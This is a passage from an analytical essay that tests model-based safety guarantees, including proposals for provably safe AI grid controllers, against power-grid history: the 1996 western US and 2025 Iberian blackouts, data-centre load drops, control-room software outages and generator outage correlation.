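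4. **Voltage controls on the lower Columbia.** In the minutes after the 1,300-megawatt line failed, automatic controls held generators within their limits and so restricted their support for the voltage. Other plants were in a mode that gave little support, and an operator intervened at one more.
5. **Customers' demand.** The standard model treated demand in the Northwest and Canada as drawing a constant current. On a hot Saturday, much of it came from the motors of air conditioners and irrigation pumps. With the other four changes in place, the simulated grid still had more damping than the real one, and changing the demand model closed most of the gap.

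The result was a good match:

| Stage | Recorded swings per second | Recorded damping | Simulated swings per second | Simulated damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 | about 0% | 0.247 | 0% |
| After generation control raised output | 0.242 | −2.66% | 0.237 | −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 | −7.62% | 0.208 | −6.35% |

However, this match was to one event whose outcome the modellers already knew, and a different model matched it too. Morison and his colleagues reproduced the growing swings with a demand model that had no motors, in which some demand drew constant power whatever the voltage. They concluded that the direct-current line and generation control had affected the swings but were not the fundamental cause, and that retuning the stabilisers at three plants in Southern California would have prevented the instability. Kosterev and his colleagues replied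 that this demand model ignored what customers were using, and that a model fitted to one set of conditions may fail in others.

That reply also applies to their own model. Two models with different explanations of the cause both reproduced the growing swings, so reproducing them cannot show that either model would predict the next event. Kosterev himself later made the point more generally in *System Model Validation* (2013), writing that engineers can tune demand models until they explain past events, but that such models predict future responses only in principle, not in detail.

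In the 1996 case, utilities also failed to act on warnings about the model itself. In the printed discussion of the 1999 paper, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote that a working group had tested the western models against many disturbances between 1988 and 1994. The group found that the models underestimated the risk of slow north–south swings, and that this could become important as imports from Canada grew. By his account, utilities had received reports of all the modelling errors described in the paper years earlier, except arguably the one involving the direct-current line. Kosterev and colleagues accepted that the utilities had approved such recommendations without carrying them out.

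Supporters of model-based guarantees can fairly cite this, because checking models against measurements is part of model-based assurance. Hauer also blamed the lapse partly on utilities losing engineers and shared knowledge during the industry's restructuring. But the assurance then came from the checking, since a proof based on the uncorrected model would have made the results look more certain without making them more accurate.

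Measurements of the real grid gave some warning on the day of the break-up. Hauer's figures for the north–south swing show damping of 8.4 percent at 10:52, close to the standard model's 8.1 percent. After a line failed at 14:52, nearly an hour before the break-up, damping was 3.7 percent. Hauer proposed that operators watch such signs directly, as a precaution against errors in the calculated limits.

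The utilities then improved their models. They used the paper's changes when they set transfer limits, and lowered one limit by 150 megawatts for the summer of 1997 because their standard software still represented the direct-current line poorly. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the western grid's coordinating council also began requiring performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years.

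### Why voltage rose in Spain

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. The panel's final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (March 2026), describes the event as the first of its kind, a chain of generators disconnecting as voltage rose.

Understanding it requires the idea of reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, coils and motors store energy in magnetic fields and return it in every cycle, while cables and lines also store energy in electric fields. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow, in megavars. It delivers no net energy, but it largely determines the voltage. Engineers say that electric fields produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up, and that magnetic fields absorb it, which pulls voltage down. A transmission line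 does both, and its net production is roughly

Q = B·V² − X·I²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one produces it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less. Overvoltage is a voltage above the range that equipment can safely bear. It can destroy insulation, so relays disconnect equipment that is exposed to it.

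Operators can hold voltage down by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Generators can do the same job faster if their controls absorb more whenever the voltage rises. Spanish rules required such voltage control from nuclear, coal, gas and large hydroelectric plants. Wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output:

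Q = P · tan φ, where cos φ is the power factor

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute with funding from the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, gives the range of power factors as 0.98 to 1. At 0.98, a group of plants producing 500 megawatts absorbs about 100 megavars. If they stop producing, they also stop absorbing, which raises the voltage even if it is already too high. According to EPRI, almost all other grids with much renewable generation gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago.

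### From swings to collapse

As in 1996, the trouble began with swings. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the panel's report, places the first episode between 12:03 and 12:08, at 0.63 swings per second, and traces it to power converters in southern Spain. An earlier report by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), had pointed to a single solar plant in the province of Badajoz. A slower swing followed between 12:19 and 12:22. It was of a well-known type in which distant parts of the European grid move against each other.

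Following its protocol, Red Eléctrica's control room reconnected transmission lines, cut scheduled exports to France by a total of 1,300 megawatts and to Portugal by 545, and set the direct-current link to France to a constant 1,000 megawatts. The swings stopped, but these measures also raised the voltage, because the extra lines produced reactive power and the lower exports left lines more lightly loaded. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings, and they would soon need them.

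The voltage began to rise at 12:32. The table combines times and quantities from the panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with those from Power Magazine.

| Time | Event | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output | about 500 |
| From 12:32:00 | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect, for unknown reasons | 208 |
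| From 12:32:00 | Net demand on local networks rises, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect | about 317 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
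| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses | |

Each disconnection removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power and left the lines around it carrying less power. Both effects raised the voltage, which triggered the next disconnection. The three large losses totaled 2,010 megawatts over about 20 seconds.

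### What the Spanish studies had shown

The system met the N-1 criterion in every calculation that the transmission operators had coordinated that morning, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. At 12:30 the voltage was within Spain's official limits. Red Eléctrica's report states that at noon there was not even a remote sign of what followed.

The day before the blackout, Red Eléctrica calculated how many voltage-controlling plants it needed for each hour. Its statement *The SO presents its report* (2025) explains that these calculations always assume that every generator complies with the rules. According to EPRI, one generator became unavailable that night, and nobody had replaced it by the next day. EPRI also notes that the number of plants scheduled to control voltage on the day of the blackout was the lowest of 2025. After the swings, the control room decided to start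 another gas plant in Andalusia, but it could not be ready before 14:00.

Red Eléctrica describes the blackout as a combination of factors beyond the N-1 criterion, which is accurate if each disconnection counts as a separate accident. But the rise in voltage linked the disconnections, and the purpose of N-1 is to prevent one loss from causing the next. The first large loss was one transformer and 355 megawatts. A national grid should survive that easily, and in theory this one could, provided that the other generators held the voltage down and stayed connected.

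According to Power Magazine, the panel found that several large conventional generators had reached the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly a generator must respond, and there was no financial consequence for failing to do so. EPRI explains that compliance was based on samples taken every five minutes, and a plant could miss a quarter of them in any hour. A plant could therefore fail to respond throughout a 90-second emergency and still comply.

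Protection settings also differed from what the rules required. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements.

The rules left little margin even when plants obeyed them. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in most of Europe, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A grid at 434 kilovolts was therefore within the rules, but if voltage rose by about one kilovolt, some plants could lawfully disconnect. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, this was a fault in the safety specification. Even a verifier's proof that voltage would stay below 435 kilovolts would have offered almost no protection.

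The official European incident scale had a similar gap. An extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) notes that Spanish voltage stayed more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds during the collapse, but the scale records a violation only after 30 seconds. None of the swings before the blackout met any of its criteria either.

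### What operators could not see

The control room had no live measurements from solar installations smaller than one megawatt, most of them on rooftops. When the second swing ended, Red Eléctrica saw that demand on the transmission grid had risen by about 845 megawatts. It later attributed nearly 700 megawatts of that increase to small installations that had reduced output or switched off. Customers were probably using about as much electricity as before, but more of it now came through the transmission grid.

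Part of the overvoltage was also not visible in voltage readings from the 400-kilovolt grid. Many Spanish solar and wind plants connect to that grid through substations that other companies own, where a transformer steps the voltage up from 220 kilovolts. These transformers can adjust their ratio only slowly, and voltage in some places was rising by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds. EPRI concludes that the first large disconnection most likely happened because voltage was too high on the 220-kilovolt side while the 400-kilovolt side was still within limits.

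Investigators have not filled all these gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some generators tripped, because their owners had no usable fault recordings. The order of events in the last seconds is also uncertain, because not all the clocks were synchronized closely enough.

The operators also had resources they could see but could not use in time. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. To connect the rest, a person had to decide and then switch each reactor.

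### Why the defence plans did not stop it

Spain and Portugal both had automatic emergency plans, and the panel found that these worked as designed. The plans were meant mainly for a shortage of generation. When plants fail, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Relays then disconnect pumps, followed by blocks of customers, until demand matches supply again.

In this event, the frequency fell only after overvoltage had disconnected a large amount of generation. Load shedding then responded to the shortage, but disconnecting customers also raises the voltage because it leaves lines more lightly loaded. EPRI considers that this may have made the overvoltage worse. Disconnecting a neighbourhood also disconnects its rooftop solar, and the panel recommended new schemes that avoid cutting off areas that are feeding power into the grid. The direct-current link kept exporting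 power until the end, in the constant-power mode that operators had chosen to damp the swings.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the European grid even with much higher inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that spinning machinery provides. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

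### Could a model have predicted it?

The physics was already known, and at least one later study suggests that ordinary calculations would have revealed the danger. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) presents simulations that Rouco and two colleagues at Comillas university made for Endesa and Iberdrola. The team reconstructed the state of the grid at 12:30 and disconnected renewable plants in the south and west step by step. At a 400-kilovolt substation in Andalusia, the voltage rose uncontrollably after a loss of 1,268 megawatts, although Spanish operating rules require the system to withstand a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts.

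They then tried two alternatives. With the plants that ran two days later, including five gas plants in Andalusia, the margin rose to 2,758 megawatts. With the original plants but without the switching of lines and reactors between 12:00 and 12:30, it rose to 2,964 megawatts. Both margins exceed the 2,010 megawatts lost in the three large disconnections, but neither reaches 3,000. The second result makes it hard to assign blame simply, because much of that switching was meant to stop the swings, which might have continued without it.

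If these simulations are right, the blackout was partly an uncovered case, because the equations could have predicted the runaway but the checks that day did not reveal it. However, EPRI notes that no public report describes which analysis tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or how they performed. The companies that paid for the simulations own plants accused of failing to control voltage, so they benefit from a finding that the operator scheduled too few plants.

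There were also ignored warnings. According to the Spanish government's committee of inquiry, cited by Rouco, companies reported unstable voltage on 31 January, 19 March, and 22 and 24 April. Shortly after 11:00 on the day of the blackout, transformers supplying the railways disconnected during a rapid rise in voltage. Red Eléctrica called this a prelude in its report. According to UKERC, the operator had already identified the lack of voltage control at renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements.

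### The dispute over responsibility

In June 2025, Red Eléctrica blamed the generating companies for the blackout, saying that some plants had disconnected wrongly and others had not controlled voltage as the rules required. The government's report, published a day earlier, found premature disconnections but also planning failures and too little capacity for voltage control (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*). Rouco, working for the companies, concluded that too little conventional generation in the south and centre had caused the blackout.

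The European panel declined to assign liability and named no single cause. Operators from unaffected countries led the panel, though its members included an expert from Red Eléctrica. After the final report, Red Eléctrica again denied wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

The parties agree on much of the physics but disagree about who should have ensured that the planners' assumptions held. If plants broke sound rules, a supporter of model-based guarantees can say that people had stopped applying the method. UKERC leans this way, calling the conditions challenging but not unmanageable. A critic can say that the operator's model did not match the actual grid if the operator relied on plants whose performance it had not checked.

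Blame matters less for a safety guarantee than for a court. The calculations assumed compliance, and that assumption was false. A proof covering every operating condition might well have exposed the thin margin that Rouco found, but it would still have needed the true settings of relays in other companies' substations and the behaviour of rooftop panels that nobody was measuring. After the blackout, Dalrymple proposed AI controllers that prove their actions safe. This proposal depends on the real grid staying consistent with the model. In Spain that condition failed first, so the evidence undermines the case for model-based guarantees more than it supports it, though by a smaller margin than in 1996.

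### Data centres that disconnect together

In July 2024, data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected together after a voltage dip. The 1,800-megawatt loss on the Eastern grid in February 2025 was the same kind of event. According to Utility Dive, such events have occurred on the Eastern and Texas grids since 2022.

The data centres were protecting their servers, which backup systems can switch to batteries or generators within moments when voltage dips. EEPower's *NERC warns AI data centers threaten grid reliability* notes that the switch can be too fast for planning models and operating procedures to capture. The grid suddenly loses demand. Frequency then rises because generators are producing too much, and voltage rises because lines are carrying less.

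Here the model covers the type of event but gets its effects wrong. Planners study short circuits on transmission lines, and they expect relays to isolate the fault while customers elsewhere keep drawing power. That was a reasonable expectation for older industrial demand. It fails when one voltage dip reaches many large buildings whose electronics all respond by ceasing to draw power from the grid, because a routine fault then removes a large city's worth of demand.

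In September 2025 NERC issued an alert that, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), focused on how companies model and simulate large customers. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks involved. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions".

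Under the alert, planners should represent data centres separately from other industry, and computers separately from cooling equipment. They should use at least the PERC1 model ("power electronic reconnecting and ceasing") or an equivalent. PERC1 requires information that planners did not usually have, such as the settings of backup power supplies, the voltages at which protection disconnects the building, and when the building will reconnect. Planners should then look for plausible events that would make many data centres drop off the grid together, and add those events to their contingency lists.

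Other actions are meant to keep the model accurate. Where possible, transmission owners should test a finished data centre by raising and lowering its voltage by 10 percent with the computers installed and running. They should also install recorders to capture how the data centre responds to real disturbances. Planners should reconsider their studies when a site changes its use, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to training AI, because a model of the old equipment may not describe the new equipment.

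The alert also exposes a gap in the existing specification. Planning rules generally don't allow a grid to lose customer demand because of an ordinary fault that relays clear correctly. But the definition of lost demand excludes reductions that customers' own equipment initiates, so a grid could pass its study even if 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared this way. The instruction to add such reductions to contingency lists partly closes the gap.

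These actions are voluntary. Companies had to report by 3 August 2026 on what they were doing, but NERC cannot penalise them for doing nothing. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) sets out two further steps needed for binding rules. NERC must first be able to register data centres as entities subject to its standards, and its draft criteria cover sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts or more. It must also adopt a standard for them, which it scheduled for board approval in December 2026.

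A supporter can cite this as evidence that the method works. Engineers noticed a condition missing from their models when it led to losses that the grid survived. They worked out its cause and began to correct the models before it produced a large blackout. Utilities in the West had similar knowledge before 1996 but did not use it.

But the condition came to light only when the grid lost demand in a way the models had not predicted, and the grid had enough spare capacity to survive. More than four years separate the earliest of these events from the planned standard, and the number of data centres has kept growing in the meantime. This kind of correction works when small failures come before large ones and leave time for repairs, so a guarantee against a catastrophe that no smaller failures come before could not rely on it.

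## How much of the reliability is due to the models?

The supporting reading's second premise is that the models are responsible for much of the grid's good record. But grids also stay up because of spare capacity, relays that isolate faults, skilled operators, engineers who repair weaknesses after each failure, and sometimes luck. The cleanest test would be to run the same grid with the same staff for several years without models. Nobody will do that, but control rooms occasionally lose their modelling software by accident.

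### When the software fails

North American companies report an event to NERC when a control centre loses important monitoring or control functions for at least 30 minutes. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 of these events, with a median length of about an hour. In 103 of them, the state estimator or contingency analysis stopped working. In another 77, the control centre lost the system that collects measurements and operates switches remotely, so the models had no fresh data. None of the 220 events led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load.

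The 231 events from 2020 to 2024 lasted 77 minutes on average, according to NERC's 2025 report, so they add up to about 300 hours. The causes in 2024 included an expired licence for a network connection and a misconfigured replacement clock. That year's 42 events again caused no loss of generation, lines or load.

The yearly count fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020, but NERC attributes part of the fall to a change in reporting. A revised standard, in force since April 2019, clearly requires a report only when a control centre loses all monitoring or all control. Many companies stopped reporting partial losses, which include the most informative cases for this question, those where the models fail and everything else keeps working.

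Taken at face value, 262 outages without any lost load (the 220 plus the 42) suggest that a grid can do without its models. A rough calculation shows how weak this evidence is. At 77 minutes each, the outages add up to about 336 hours. The North American data for 1984 to 2002 contain about 34 large blackouts a year, or one every 258 hours. But each outage affected only one control centre. About four fifths were at transmission companies, of which there were 341, and most of the rest were at the 15 or so regional coordinators that oversee them. An average outage therefore covered perhaps 1 percent of the continent's grid. If losing the software made no difference to the risk, the expected number of large blackouts in the affected areas during those hours would be

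336 / 258 × 0.01 ≈ 0.013

If losing it made a large blackout a hundred times as likely, the expected number of large blackouts would be 1.3, with still a 27 percent chance of seeing none. NERC's finding covers losses of any size, so it is somewhat stronger evidence about small ones.

The outages are also not a random sample of grid conditions. The Midwest had four such outages in 2025, averaging 84 minutes, according to figures reprinted in the North Dakota Transmission Authority's *Resilience of the Electric Grid in North Dakota* (2026). All four happened during or shortly after routine maintenance, which companies can schedule for quiet periods. On a quiet day the grid is well inside its limits, so an operator who goes an hour without seeing contingency analysis results probably misses nothing important.

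Besides, a control room that has lost its software still benefits from models. The transfer limits engineers calculated earlier still apply, and the regional coordinator usually has its own state estimator covering the same area.

The relays keep working too. Each one compares measurements at its own location with fixed settings, and opens circuit breakers when it detects a fault. From 2020 to 2024, North America's protection systems operated about 90,800 times, or about 50 times a day, and NERC classed 5,699 of those operations, 6.3 percent, as incorrect. Relays are probably the strongest alternative to the models as an explanation for why single faults stay small. But incorrect operations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission events that companies reported in 2024. Relays also depend on models, because engineers calculate the settings from models of how current flows during a fault.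 Wrong settings accounted for 26 percent of the incorrect operations in 2024.

The Task Force that investigated the blackout of 14 August 2003 reported that the regional coordinator's state estimator was out of action for most of the afternoon, and that alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped without its operators noticing. Three major lines then failed over about half an hour, and nobody restored the N-1 margin before the cascade began. This is a single case, and untrimmed trees and poor training also contributed to the blackout. Still, it is better evidence of the software's value than several hundred uneventful hours, because operators needed the software that afternoon.

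### Operators who improvise

Some researchers who have spent years watching control rooms attribute most of the reliability to the people in them. Their work grew out of the study of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technical systems and almost never have a serious accident. The first studies covered aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control. *The Resilient Organization* (Boin and van Eeten, 2013) summarises the research as finding that these organisations share high technical competence, a clear idea of which events must never happen, elaborate procedures, and a culture that values caution. They also have a formal hierarchy that gives way to small, improvising teams in an emergency.

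Emery Roe and Paul Schulman applied this approach to the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, and were there during the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. California had recently split up its utilities and let markets do much of the power plant scheduling. Plants were supposed to commit their output in advance, leaving about 1 percent of demand for a real-time market. During the crisis, generating companies held back capacity to raise prices, and on some days about 10,000 of 40,000 megawatts remained unscheduled until the last minute.

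The control room had about 15 core operators, supported by a much larger staff of analysts, many with doctorates. Boin and van Eeten describe how the organisation adapted. Analysts moved into the control room to help with decisions as they arose. Operators illegally telephoned generating companies, off the record, to tell them how close the grid was to collapse. This persuaded some companies to sell power they had been withholding, though at very high prices.

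*Systems that Should Have Failed*, by de Bruijne and van Eeten, reports that California had rolling blackouts on eight days, for a total of 27 hours. Customers went without the equivalent of at most an hour's supply for every home in the state, which was within the normal range of the old utilities' yearly performance. If that range includes faults on local wires, the comparison understates how unusual the blackouts were, because failures of the bulk system leave the average American customer without power for only about seven minutes in a quiet year. But the grid did not collapse, although overloads and breaches of operating rules became more common.

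De Bruijne and van Eeten found something similar at the Dutch mobile network KPN Mobile. Between 1996 and 2001, its number of customers grew sevenfold and its number of services sixfold, while it cut costs. The share of calls that connected and finished properly rose steadily, and incidents affecting customers increased by only 50 percent. In both organisations, reliability came to depend less on long-term planning and formal procedures and more on experience, improvisation and informal deals in real time.

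Roe and Schulman conclude in *High Reliability Management* that, in general, formal design and technology have severe limits compared with operators' skills, experience and knowledge. If they are right, the supporting reading is wrong to credit the models for the grid's reliability. A model describes the situations that somebody studied in advance, and on this view the grid survives other situations because people cope with them.

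The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a technical system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident, however good its staff. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with little slack in between. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add interactions of their own. The two properties also require conflicting styles of management, because tight coupling calls for central control and strict drill, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to use their judgment.

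De Bruijne and van Eeten argue that California's experience fits neither theory. Both would have predicted that breaking up the utilities would damage reliability, Perrow's because it made the grid more complex, and high-reliability theory because it left no single organisation in command. Tight coupling even helped, since operators could point out to reluctant companies that a collapse would hurt them too.

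However, surviving one crisis is weak evidence against Perrow, because his theory allows for long periods without an accident. In September 2011, a cascade that began in Arizona took about 11 minutes to black out San Diego, which is in the same California operator's area.

The research on operators is also flawed, as Boin and van Eeten acknowledge, because researchers tend to infer that an organisation was resilient because it survived. Survival can therefore hardly count as evidence for the theory. They point out that NASA had many of the characteristics the theory recommends and lost two space shuttles. The California operators often credited luck. One shift manager recalled catching a problem only because a voltage change happened to be made at the right moment.

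The time available probably matters more than either theory suggests. California's shortages developed over hours, which gave operators time to make telephone calls. In Spain in 2025, the final collapse took less than 90 seconds, and a gas plant that operators had already decided to start was still more than an hour from coming online. Operators' judgment can therefore explain much of how grids get through shortages, but little of how they avoid fast cascades. Once a cascade is under way, only automatic devices and margins set beforehand can stop it, and engineers rely largely on models to design the devices and set the margins.

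### Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern brought ice and prolonged cold to the eastern two-thirds of the United States and parts of Canada from 23 to 27 January 2026. About a million customers lost power because ice knocked down trees and local lines, but bulk grid operators did not have to shed any load. Robb, NERC's chief executive, told Congress there had been no cascades or voltage instability.

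Between 24 January and 3 February, grid authorities declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level, which means that load shedding is imminent or has begun. The grid may have been further from disaster than that definition implies, since operators shed load in only one of the 21 alerts at that level in 2024. Most of the 21 came from two areas outside the United States with weak connections to their neighbours, and one of those areas had to declare such an alert before it could ask for help.

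The comparison with earlier storms is more informative. Operators shed load for 70.5 hours in the cold of February 2021 and 35.5 hours in Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, but not at all in Fern. Robb attributed this to years of work preparing power plants for winter after those two storms, along with new practices and NERC's outreach. Plant failures were far fewer than in either storm, and gas supply held up much better. NERC is not a neutral judge, because it helped write the winter standards it credits. But better plant performance in the cold is what one would expect if the preparations had worked. Performance had also already improved in the hardest winter week of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's account of NERC's findings.

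Robb also gave two reasons unrelated to preparation: the storm was less cold than forecast, and many schools and businesses closed, which reduced demand. The federal energy department issued 20 emergency orders, and grid operators said the plants covered by them had contributed materially. In New England, stored oil and gas kept the power on.

| Factor | What it affected | Can operators count on it next time? |
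|---|---|---|
| Winter preparation of plants and gas supply | Fewer plants failed | Largely, if owners keep it up, though a colder storm would test it harder |
| Weather milder than forecast | Less heating demand, and probably fewer plant failures | No |
| Closed schools and businesses | Less demand | Only in part |
| Emergency orders and stored fuel | More supply in the tightest regions | If the government acts again and the fuel is there |
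| Operators' precautions, such as postponing maintenance | More plants and lines in service | Yes |

The effects of preparation and mild weather are hard to separate because cold both raises demand and stops power plants. Fewer plants would have failed in a milder storm even without preparation. A review by NERC and federal regulators, still underway when Robb testified, is meant to examine plant failures and the effect of the new winter standards. It may narrow the uncertainty, but even perfect data would not give each factor a fixed share of the credit.

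The earlier example of ten 100-megawatt generators shows why. Suppose that in severe cold each unprepared generator has a 10 percent chance of being out of service, and that winter preparation halves this. Suppose also that closures reduce demand from 800 to 700 megawatts. The probability of a shortage is then:

| | Demand of 800 MW | Demand of 700 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared generators | 7.0% | 1.3% |
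| Prepared generators | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Together the two changes reduce the probability by 6.9 percentage points. Preparation accounts for 5.9 of those points (85 percent) if it is counted first, but only 1.2 (17 percent) if the closures are counted first. Both calculations are correct. The order matters because either change alone would have removed most of the risk, leaving little for the other to remove.

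The models' contribution during Fern is even harder to isolate. NERC's long-term assessment had already identified many of the risks that the storm exposed, and operators used forecasts to decide how much to prepare. But the temperature forecast predicted worse conditions than occurred, so operators overprepared, which in effect gave them extra spare capacity. An equal error in the other direction might have led to load shedding.

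### Margins that come out of models

A defender of the models can reply that spare capacity and good judgment themselves depend partly on models. Planners use the loss-of-load expectation to decide how much spare generating capacity to keep, and operators use contingency analysis to decide how much of a line's capacity to leave unused. The Midwest's grid operator, MISO, uses a risk model to identify dangerous days and secures more reserves for them. California ISO's *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability* describes how engineers use contingency analysis during fires and extreme weather to find the potential losses that would do the most damage. The improvisation of 2001 also relied on models, because analysts adapted software built for planning outages so that operators could quickly compare their options when something went wrong. Crediting the models only with the reliability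 that spare capacity and good judgment don't explain would therefore give them too little credit.

The failures support this reply, because errors in the models would do no harm if the models contributed nothing to reliability. In August 1996 the western grid had its usual relays, staff and reserves, and these did not make up for the errors in the standard model, though several of these safeguards also malfunctioned that day.

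But operators can also use a model to justify a smaller margin. In the earlier example, three lines can each carry 500 megawatts in an emergency. An operator who could not calculate how power redistributes after a failure might limit the total transfer to 500 megawatts, which any one of the lines could carry alone. With contingency analysis, the operator can allow 1,000. Customers get cheaper power, but the grid is no safer than under the cruder rule and can no longer survive losing two lines at once.

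*Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman, 2015) describes this effect in California. In 2004 the grid operator adopted software that chose the cheapest combination of power plants every five minutes. Some early errors were obvious, such as an instruction to dispatch 5 million megawatts, about nine times North America's average consumption. Later errors were harder to detect, and operators could no longer tell why the software gave some of its instructions. They worked around it by altering the demand forecasts they fed it, and engineers then used these workarounds to tune it. One operator complained that a later, more comprehensive system, which included a state estimator, "squeezes every megawatt out of the system" and left nothing to help out with except the reserves. The software was meant to replace the operators' judgment, so their views may be one-sided, but one would expect a program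 built to minimise cost to reduce slack.

If operators had run the grid as hard as they do now but without the models, failures would very likely have been far more common. If they had widened their margins instead, much of the loss would have been higher costs rather than more blackouts. Nobody has measured how much of the models' benefit is safety and how much is economy. This matters for guaranteed safe AI, because operators who relied on a proof to run closer to the limits would use up the margin that has so far absorbed the models' errors.

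## Have predicted failure rates matched what happened?

Operators who give up safety margin because of a computed probability need that probability to be right. The usual test is calibration, which means that events given a 10 percent probability should happen about 10 percent of the time. A guarantee for AI would also come as a probability or a bound on one, so calibration is the fairest test that older engineering can offer. Contingency analysis gives only yes-or-no answers, so it can't be tested this way. But grid planners compute how often supply will fall short, and nuclear engineers compute how often a reactor core will melt. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges, crediting theory with a large fall in the rate of collapse.

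### One day in ten years

Most North American planners aim for the "one-in-ten" standard. This usually means that a lack of generating capacity should force operators to disconnect customers on no more than one day in ten years, on average. Some planners read it as 24 hours of disconnections in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. If a typical shortage lasts five hours, the first reading allows one shortage per decade and the second allows nearly five. Neither reading limits how many customers lose power.

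*Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America* (Murphy, Apt and colleagues, 2018) describes how planners check a system against the standard. Planners reduce several years of each generator's history to one number, roughly the probability that it is out of service when the grid needs it. They combine these numbers into a probability distribution for total available capacity, then compare that with forecast demand to get the loss-of-load expectation.

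The combining step can proceed one generator at a time. Let Pₙ(x) be the probability that exactly x megawatts are out of service among the first n generators. If the next generator has capacity c and outage rate q, then

Pₙ₊₁(x) = (1 − q) · Pₙ(x) + q · Pₙ(x − c)

The formula uses the same q for every x, so it treats the new generator as equally likely to fail whether all the others are running or half have already stopped. This independence assumption matters far more for large shortages than for small ones.

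A grid with 100 equal generators, each out of service 5 percent of the time, has five out on average. If outages are independent, the chance that 20 or more are out at a given moment is about one in ten million. If cold spells occur 1 percent of the time and raise every generator's outage rate to 25 percent, the average outage rate barely changes, but the chance that 20 or more are out rises to nearly one in a hundred.

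| Assumption | Average outage rate | Chance that 20 or more are out | Expected time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, always 5% | 5% | 1 in 9.5 million | 3 seconds |
| Independent, always 5.2% | 5.2% | 1 in 5 million | 6 seconds |
| 5%, but 25% during cold spells | 5.2% | 1 in 111 | 79 hours |

The last two rows have the same average. A planner who measured every generator's outage rate perfectly but assumed that outages were independent would still underestimate the chance of a large loss by a factor of about 46,000.

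Reserves bought on this basis would be too small. If demand is constant at 86 generators' worth, a shortage occurs only when at least 15 generators are out. Assuming independent outages gives 1.8 hours of shortage a year, which meets the 2.4-hour standard. With the cold spells, the true figure is about 88 hours. The example is simplified, but assuming constant demand probably understates the planner's error, because real demand for heating peaks in the same cold weather that stops the plants.

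### Plants that fail together

For a long time, nobody outside the industry could properly check the independence assumption because the records of individual generators were not public. Murphy and Apt worked with a co-author at NERC, which holds those records. They reconstructed each generator's hourly availability from more than two million reports of full and partial outages from 2012 to 2015. The reports covered about 8,000 generators and 85 percent of capacity in the contiguous United States and the Canadian provinces.

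Their main test checked whether generators fail independently. They cut each generator's history into blocks of hours and drew blocks from it at random, separately for every generator. This preserves how often each one fails and how long it stays out, but removes any tendency to fail at the same time as others. They did this 1,000 times for each of eight regions to see how much capacity could be out at once if failures were independent. A region failed the test if its real outages exceeded the 99 percent confidence band from these simulations anywhere in the upper half of the distribution.

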